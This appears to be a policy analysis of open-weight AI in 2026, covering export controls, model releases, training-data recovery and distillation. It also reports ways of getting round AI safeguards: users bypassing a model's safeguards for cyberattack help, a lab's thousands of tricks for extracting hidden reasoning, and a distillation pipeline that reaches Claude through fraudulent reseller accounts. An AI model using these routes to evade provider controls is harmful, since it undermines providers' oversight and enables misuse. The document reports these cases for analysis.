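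Ten days later the government used compulsion. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the Commerce Department cited reports that users could get around these safeguards to obtain help with cyberattacks. It used its export-control powers to give Anthropic 90 minutes to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no way to admit only American citizens, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer believes that no government had previously used export controls in this way to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

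The order restricted access by nationality, so it affected foreigners working in the United States as well as customers abroad. Some members of an international team might be allowed to use a tool but not to share it with their foreign colleagues. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that its business was significantly harmed when its Canadian teams lost access. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect information on users' citizenship. At about the same time, officials reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

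The 18-day order showed that a government can withdraw a closed model within hours, even after the public has started using it, because customers never had the weights. But the order did not change the public floor, since anyone who had downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it throughout. HSF Kramer asks whether businesses outside the United States should keep relying on American AI that may suddenly disappear. If many of them switch to open-weight models, the developers who keep raising the floor will have gained customers because of the order.

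Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That is true of weights already online, but the June order suggests that officials might act against an American model before its developer uploads it, at least until a court objects. Legion's lawsuit may help settle how far these powers go. By July, some people in Washington were discussing banning open-weight models from particular countries, or labeling each model with its country of origin. A ban would stop American companies, but no one else, from using Kimi. If it also applied to the government, officials could no longer be sure that their own capability is at least F.

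### China's draft export catalogue

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and covered models the companies had not yet released. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* noted that industry participants had reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

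On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The rest are in solar power and biomedicine. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and the state news agency, in Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), describe its outline. More detail comes from 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation of the "Chinese AI ban" by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account that the state broadcaster CCTV runs. The main AI provisions are these:

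| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Core technology of large models trained on "core data"; agents built for defence, central government work or critical infrastructure; AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |
| Licence | Large models trained on "important data"; the largest and most capable models; AI-assisted searching for software flaws; design of some AI chips |
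| Licence, granted almost automatically | Open-source release of AI technology; computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad; joint research with foreign resources |
| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a model through an online service, website or app |

Chinese law grades data by how much damage their misuse could do. "Core data" matter most to national security, and "important data" rank one step below. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) calls core data "national key sensitive data". A model trained on core data falls under the ban even if it is small and not very capable, because the ministries want to protect the data.

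For other models, the draft's thresholds include more than 10²⁶ operations in training (the figure the American rule had used), more than 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Size is a crude measure, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters. The ranking works better because it moves with the frontier, and it will usually include any Chinese model that is about to raise the level of ability available to the public.

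Suppose Moonshot trains a model with 3 trillion parameters on ordinary web text. While the weights are on its own computers in China, they are a restricted technology. Uploading them to a foreign website is an export, so Moonshot needs a licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as the company files its declaration. After the upload the model is public, and anyone may pass it on without a licence. If Moonshot had added core data to the training text, it could not lawfully publish the model. A lawyer who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that companies can apply for permission to export restricted technologies but not prohibited ones.

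The Commerce Department's June order stopped foreigners from using a model through an online service but did nothing about published weights. The Chinese ministries' draft would let foreigners use a restricted model freely through a service but require a licence before its weights leave the country. The Chinese approach comes closer to controlling the publication of weights, which raises the level of capability available to everyone. It would have officials decide just before publication whether to allow it, even if they have promised to say yes for now.

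The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have been reported by early December, but a temporary rule took effect on 16 October and will apply until the final version takes effect. It requires companies to register before they export any technology on the list. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases. The new system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the world, on 4 November, less than three weeks after the rule took effect.

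### Will Beijing close its best models?

Since DeepSeek released R1, observers have predicted that the Chinese government would eventually force its companies to stop publishing weights. Catherine Thorbecke argues more cautiously in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Gradient Flow had earlier judged that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, though it no longer took future releases for granted.

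Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules than the ministries have proposed. At a May 2026 meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Companies would only have to file a notice to release basic technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls, and technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed. The October draft is similar, but it offers open-source releases a near-automatic licence where Chen wanted an assessment. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar companies from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the clause on flaws would rule out publishing most of today's best models, since a good programming model can usually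 find flaws in code.

Webster doubts that Chinese developers will generally stop publishing weights soon. The government could certainly make them stop, he writes, so it must have judged that DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were acceptable risks. He thinks officials have little fear of dissidents with AI, because people in China have to identify themselves to get online and reach large audiences, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He takes cyberattacks more seriously. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to it would damage the country's reputation. But China was already exposed to skilled foreign hackers, and using a dangerous model still takes expertise and computing power. Webster thinks the risk of biological and chemical weapons could also lead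 the government to stop publication, though officials could instead require developers to leave certain information out of the training data.

Another of his explanations is that Chinese companies are about six months behind American ones, so officials in Beijing can expect a new danger to appear in an American model first and still have time to stop a Chinese release. This works only while they can see what American models do. If the United States moved its best models into a secret project, China would lose much of that warning. Nobody has evidence on whether officials would then hold back releases they would otherwise have allowed or keep approving them without knowing what to look for.

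A senior engineer at Z.ai argued to Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the one country that has them, the United States, already owns better models. If a Chinese company took the lead, publishing its weights would give the United States a model better than its own, which it could run more widely than China could because it has more chips. Beijing may therefore tolerate open weights only while China trails, and be most likely to turn to secrecy if China takes the lead. Cheung and Wang expect a more limited change, with tiers in which frontier models face review and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

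The companies might also close their models without a government order. Webster names revenue and their own safety concerns as possible reasons. The effect on the floor would depend on which companies kept publishing. Alibaba has already kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed, but other Chinese companies were still publishing strong models, so the public lost little overall capability. A withdrawal by Moonshot at the end of 2026 would have mattered more.

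The evidence from October and November suggests that open releases will continue for the time being. After months of discussion, the ministries could easily have demanded an assessment before each major release, but they chose a quick licence instead. AsiaOne reports that they also intend to leave most AI technology freely exportable. None of this rules out the stronger secret model for the army that Amodei fears.

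### What the two governments could do together

A joint agreement between China and the United States would achieve more than separate policies, because each government can restrain only its own developers. The two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents that could threaten national security. A pact to stop companies from publishing their best models would be far more ambitious.

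The effect of stopping releases in both countries would depend on the best developer elsewhere. By Epoch AI's figures, open models trail closed ones by an average of 8 points, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Suppose both governments stopped all new releases tomorrow, and assume the next-best publisher, say in Europe, was 18 months behind the frontier, or 21 points. The best open models would stop improving for about 11 months, until that publisher caught up with them, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 21. After that, open models would improve as fast as the frontier again, so the two governments would keep the wider gap unless a third country sped up.

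The two governments would gain much less against each other, because stopping public releases doesn't change S − R, the lead of one over the other. An agreement would mainly widen their lead over criminals, small companies and the rest of the world. That may be reason enough for a state that worries about hackers or terrorists, but it is almost irrelevant to one that hopes to overtake its main rival.

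Such an agreement would be easier to check than most arms control. When a company publishes weights, the other side can download and test them without sending inspectors into a laboratory. Violations would be harder to prove if a government gave weights privately to its allies, or let a company's weights leak and blamed thieves. The agreement would also do nothing about models that companies had already published.

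China would probably also ask for something in return, because it would lose the commercial and diplomatic benefits of publishing. American developers of the best closed models would give up very little, since they don't publish their weights anyway. A narrower deal, such as one that held back only models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biology, might be easier to reach. The Chinese draft already bans the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, and the American review of new models concentrates on hacking, so the two governments share some concerns.

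## What does an open-weight release reveal, and what does it withhold?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, it also provided the software to run them, a licence, a 47-page technical report and some of the engineering code, but not the training data. This was a generous release for a model so close to the frontier, yet it still left other developers far from being able to make K3 themselves.

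### Inside the Kimi K3 release

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot AI had to publish the architecture with them, because nobody can run the model without knowing the size and order of every layer. The company's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, the pieces of text produced by a component called the tokenizer. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token.

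codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* uses a settings file to identify which 24 layers use full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. The other 69 use a method that needs less computation and whose memory stays the same size however long the text is.

The licence lets anyone run, modify and fine-tune K3 without paying. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, but internal use is exempt. An intelligence service could therefore run K3 for its own analysts without paying or notifying Moonshot, as long as it kept the outputs to itself.

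Moonshot could have kept Kimi K3's training methods secret, since users don't need them to run the model, but it described many of them. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), estimates that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. It attributes the gain to the new architecture together with "refined training and data recipes".

genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes the post-training. Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields (general work, agent tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. During training and testing, the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers where a model can try things out safely.

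Developers usually keep their infrastructure code private, but Moonshot published some of its own. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by Diogenes, lists six repositories under permissive licences. They include the code for the more efficient attention method, a library for spreading the experts across many chips, and the system that ran the sandboxes.

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it collected its datasets but did not release them. An outsider can now start the same kind of sandbox, but has to create the tasks and the tests for whether the model has succeeded.

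### What a detailed report can leave out

Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives precise details without giving away the company's training recipe. It lists 28.5 trillion tokens of training text. Z.ai's researchers say they trained a classifier on Wikipedia entries to find useful facts in otherwise mediocre web pages. They also collected about 10 million pairs of software problems and proposed fixes, which came to 160 billion tokens after filtering. The report gives some reinforcement-learning settings to two decimal places.

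To rebuild the dataset, a reader would still need the documents, the trained classifiers and the share of each source in the mix. For the last stage of post-training, Z.ai says only that it mixed the prompts "in appropriate proportions". It names three kinds of reward (fixed rules, models that score an answer, and language models that judge it) and explains the weaknesses of each, but a reader can't reconstruct the judging models from that.

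Companies publish some of their failed experiments. Z.ai found that certain fast routines for choosing which earlier tokens to attend to made reinforcement learning collapse after a few steps, because they didn't always choose the same tokens for the same input. A slower, repeatable routine fixed it. In another test, a simple scheme for reducing the computation used by attention lowered a smaller model's score on long documents by 30 points. According to arxiviq, *Kimi K3* reports that training became unstable when Moonshot started the model's image-reading component from an existing model, so Moonshot trained that part from scratch. Such warnings can save a rival weeks of expensive work. But the company decides which failures to share, and outsiders have to repeat the others.

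The documentation can also be older than the model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the download page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training. The score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The only technical report that Z.ai cites there is the February report on GLM-5, which predates this work. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai used an AI agent to check that training tasks were solvable, and that it automated the production of reward signals. Outsiders therefore know roughly what Z.ai did, but they don't have the tasks or the reward pipelines.

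Withholding the data is normal. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for a data recipe. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included one.

Some developers do publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. Falk's *What would it take for AI to be open?* describes how a Swiss public consortium did much the same with Apertus. RedMonk lists the five components that the G7 governments use to grade openness, and the table compares K3 with OLMo 3 on each.

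| Component | Kimi K3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published, with intermediate copies |
| Code to run the model | Published | Published |
| Training code | Parts published | Published |
| Training data | Description only | Published |
| Limits on use | Conditions for large commercial users | Permissive licence |

With OLMo 3, a researcher who has enough chips can change one part of the training recipe, retrain the model and measure the effect. But the largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as K3, and is far less capable. The complete recipes available to the public are for models well behind the frontier, so they don't reveal what a state would most want to hide.

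### Recovering the data from the weights

If developers don't publish their data, outsiders can try to work backwards from the weights, which the European Open Source AI Index calls "the most inscrutable component" of a model. Outsiders can recover some information this way, but not a training recipe.

The most direct method is to look for text the model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through each book, which produced about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone.

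The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires the model to give each correct token an average probability of about 87 per cent. At 50 per cent per token, the model would reproduce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. A result above the threshold is therefore very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage.

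Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words of its first chapter.

The passage test can confirm a suspicion, but the tester must already have the text, though the Harry Potter result shows that a few opening words are sometimes enough to extract the rest. That also matters to a state that trains a model on classified documents. But a famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web, and a model is much less likely to reproduce in full a document that appears only once in its training data. If a test fails, the document may still have been in the data, because models don't memorise everything they train on. Even a long list of memorised books wouldn't show how the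 developer filtered the web or what share of the data was code.

Another approach is to look for data that would have had a similar effect to the unknown training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The difference shows the direction in which the unknown data moved the weights. Their method then searches a large collection of public text for documents that would push the original weights in a similar direction.

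They tested this on a model that sorts news stories by topic. When trained on randomly chosen documents, the model sorted 65 per cent of the stories correctly. Training on the selected documents instead raised that to 80 per cent, about two-thirds of the way to their target of 88 per cent. They also tested a language model on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The selected documents lowered its perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model.

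These are useful substitutes for the missing data. The method needs both sets of weights and a public collection that contains similar data. Morris and colleagues tested it on classification and on fine-tuning with example texts. Reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model writes its own training text and the developer's main contribution is the test that scores it. Someone could compare GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which share a base model, but even finding closely matching documents wouldn't reveal Z.ai's reward pipelines.

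The tokenizer reveals a little about the mix of text used in training. Developers build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of characters or fragments in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects the sample's contents. In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate that 39 per cent of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. However, developers can train the model itself on a different mix.

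### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1 from its paper

Rivals have gained more from published methods than from anything they have extracted from weights. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1-preview that a model could become much better at mathematics by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model.

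The central method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer and has it write a group of solutions. Each solution i gets a reward Rᵢ, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the group as a whole:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

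Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive A more likely and those in solutions with a negative A less likely. Suppose 8 of 32 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 32 are right or all 32 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

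Using GRPO and simple automatic rewards, DeepSeek raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The formula fits on one line and anyone can use it. But it works only on problems of the right difficulty, and DeepSeek did not publish its problems or its training code, so anyone who copies the formula has to build their own collection of suitable problems. Z.ai, which also uses GRPO, chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve.

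Days after R1 came out, the company Hugging Face started Open R1, a public project to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out. It planned to reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions, then the reinforcement learning, and finally the whole sequence from a base model. For the first step, by May 2025 the project had 350,000 checked solutions and a model with 7 billion parameters that roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. Open R1 replaced the missing data by using R1's published weights to generate solutions, which it couldn't have done with the paper alone. It never trained a full-size R1 from scratch.

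Reproducing DeepSeek's reinforcement learning from its paper alone was harder. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored only 30 on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for a model of the same size. The researchers concluded that DeepSeek's paper left out important details. They made four changes to GRPO, called the new method DAPO, and reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

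One of those changes was to the limits on how far a single update can move a token's probability. The usual limit was 0.2 in both directions, and the team raised the upper one to 0.28 so that training could make unlikely but promising ideas more probable faster. *GLM-5*, published eleven months later, gives the same limits of 0.2 and 0.28. DeepSeek's omission had delayed a strong team by about two months, but the team's solution then became common practice.

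Chinese developers now routinely build on each other's papers. K3's full-attention layers use a compression method from DeepSeek-V2, and K3 improves on DeepSeek-V3's method of balancing work among the experts, as genaiassembling points out. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits a model's attention to the earlier tokens that matter most. Z.ai needed about 20 billion training tokens to adapt its model, about 2 per cent of the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used, and the adapted model did about as well as the original on long documents.

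### Using a model and making the next one

Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can adapt an open-weight model but can't rebuild it. A leak of a state's weights would therefore raise the public floor differently from a leak of its recipe. Suppose a secret model scores 90 on some scale, the public floor is 80, and the weights leak. The floor jumps to 90 at once and then rises at whatever pace public developers can manage. If the recipe leaks instead, the floor stays at 80 until somebody with enough chips trains a new model. After that it may rise faster than before, since many developers can reuse the methods.

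From June 2026, for example, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and start from almost the same point as Z.ai's own engineers. They could make it write in a particular style or work with a company's internal software. But to more than double its score on ExploitBench, as Z.ai did by August, they would have needed thousands of suitable tasks, reliable ways to score them and the computing power to train on them.

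GLM-5.3 also shows that the line between using a model and making one is not sharp. Z.ai made this substantial advance without a new round of pre-training. A state with good engineers and its own tasks could take public weights equally far without learning how to train a base model. It would still depend on foreign companies for the next base model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that when developers withhold data and code, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

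A strong open-weight model can also help whoever downloads it work out the methods its developer withheld. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can improve small models by post-training them, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also sped up some of the low-level code that runs its own architecture, cutting the time for one routine from 284 to 114 milliseconds. These are narrow engineering tasks, far from designing a frontier training run. But as open-weight models get better at AI research, each release will do more to help others build the next model, even if its developer publishes no report.

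### How much of the recipe can a state protect?

Several teams often arrive at the same good idea at about the same time. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Both Chinese companies had found that they didn't need the more complicated techniques many researchers expected, such as searching through a tree of possible steps. OpenAI had shown only that such a model was possible, and they worked out how to build one within about four months.

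In other cases, it is unclear whether one lab learned a technique from another. In February 2026, Z.ai described a change to Muon, the algorithm it uses to adjust weights in training. The change separates the parts of a matrix that belong to different attention heads, the units that compare tokens in parallel. In July, Moonshot described what looks like the same change in K3. Moonshot may have read Z.ai's report or had the idea independently. A state that published nothing could prevent others from learning such a change from its reports, but not from discovering it themselves.

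People also take methods with them when they change jobs. California, where many American AI companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI. A government project could be much stricter, with security clearances and prison sentences for anyone who leaks. But its first researchers would come from companies and universities where former colleagues know the same things, so classification could protect only what they learned after joining.

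The RAND study found that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, which allows a rough estimate of what that later knowledge is worth. If a secret project improved at that pace for a year and outsiders learned nothing, they would need 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power as the project for the same result. If outsiders independently found three-quarters of the same improvements, measured in halvings, the advantage would fall to 2^(3/8), or about 1.3, and a rival could make up for it with 30 per cent more chips. The estimate shows how quickly rediscovery reduces the value of a secret method, although the three-quarters is a guess and nobody seems to have measured the real share.

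Some parts of the recipe should stay secret longer than others. A formula such as GRPO is short, and a competent team can test it within days of hearing about it. A collection of 10,000 training tasks with reliable scoring is much harder to pass on in conversation or to guess from a model's behaviour. A rival can build its own, but that takes money and months of work. Records of failed experiments are also fairly safe, because a finished model shows little trace of them and outsiders are unlikely to reconstruct the full list. A state that wanted to protect its methods would do best to guard its tasks, data pipelines and experimental records, and to assume that any idea it can explain in a paragraph will soon be public.

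A secret project would have an advantage over Moonshot and Z.ai because it could read all their reports and publish nothing in return. But it would miss the kind of help DeepSeek got after releasing R1, when outsiders found weaknesses in its method and published fixes.

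## Would public models keep improving if frontier models were withdrawn?

The claim that secrecy is pointless assumes that public models will keep improving whatever a state does. So far, open-weight developers have worked alongside companies that sell access to better models, and some of their progress may depend on that access. If a government took over the leading companies and stopped them from selling their best models, open-weight developers would lose that access.

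Other developers can obtain frontier advances by training on a closed model's outputs, reading published research, hiring people who worked on the advance, or stealing the weights. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this the "four minute mile" effect: once one laboratory succeeds, others put more effort into the same problem. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Reasoning models spread in the same way after o1, and some followers used several times less computing power.

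Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas alone let poorer developers keep up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ideas and staff also move towards the richer companies, which read their rivals' papers. A developer that understood a new closed model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Epoch finds training on closed models' outputs the most convincing explanation for how poorer developers keep up, so losing access to those outputs would matter most.

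### How distillation works

In the original method, which three Google researchers described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities. As Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, outsiders can only collect the teacher's text and train on that. For a Chinese developer using Claude, the process has roughly five steps:

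1. The developer gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers go through resellers known as transfer stations, which spread requests over thousands of accounts, many of them opened with false identities or stolen cards.
2. It sends prompts that call for a particular skill, such as repairing a program, and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out bad answers and tidies the rest.
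4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the saved answers.
5. It improves the student further with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student thought only 10 per cent likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it thought 90 per cent likely adds 0.1. The student therefore learns most from the places where the teacher did something it would not have done.

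The fifth step doesn't require a teacher model. Copying can't replace this step because the student model has to produce the attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the computing power.

Reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy because it shows how the teacher model reached an answer. Anthropic gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the full reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign with the few tricks that worked.

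Developers also use closed models to do research work. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and that Z.ai used it to write training tasks, score data and judge other models' answers. This help may be worth as much as the copied answers, since tasks and scoring are hard to copy, and it would also end if the closed models were withdrawn.

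### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had hidden where their requests came from (The News International, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

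Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. It reported larger figures in September. The table gives Anthropic's counts, all of which are minimums.

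| Developer | February 2026 | September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

The totals are misleading because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot about 250,000 if its campaign lasted all three months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that the earlier counts are a company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

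The counts also mix different activities. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models', and saved at least some of them for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. That data ended up with an American company, which gives states a good reason to run downloaded weights on their own machines.

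The US government went further than the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six developers and called distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to accept because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek's later updates to V3 might explain part of the list.

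### What the accused companies answered

The fiercest dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot in July of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported a mocking reply from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team. Xia wrote that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

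The reply is only partly convincing. As Uren (2026) noted at the time in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic had first released Fable in early June, before the export order took it offline, and access returned around 1 July. Fifteen days is far too short to train K3 from scratch, but it may be long enough to add some fine-tuning data to a nearly finished model. But Anthropic's September account gives Kratsios little support. The company writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.ai's. Most of the Moonshot traffic it describes in detail went to Opus, an older line.

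China's government rejected the charge and said the country's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers consulted by Shen also saw too little evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not responded to the state newspaper Global Times by the time it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as a company that had bought transcripts of other people's conversations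 with Claude.

Tian is right that the technique is common. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Lambert's team used millions of hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to generate training text for OLMo 3. The American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It could do so legally because K2.5 is an open-weight model. The dispute is mainly about permission, which matters legally but doesn't affect how much one model learns from another's output.

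### How much does distillation add?

Epoch AI's best guess, based on evidence it calls patchy, is that distillation lets a developer reach broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's solutions, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distillation seemed to reduce the pre-training needed by a factor of a hundred or more on one mathematics benchmark, but by a factor of only a few on a science benchmark. OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, though some of that advantage must have come from improvements other than distillation.

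A rough calculation turns this into time. Suppose distillation is worth a factor k in computing power, and that better methods and more chips together multiply a developer's effective computing power by g each year. Losing distillation then sets the developer back by

delay = log k / log g years

With k = 3 and RAND's figure for better methods alone (g ≈ 2.8), the delay is about 13 months. If the developer also doubles its chips every year, g is about 5.7 and the delay falls to under 8 months. Either way, the developer loses that time once and then progresses at the old speed. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the developer would keep its saved transcripts and look for other teachers.

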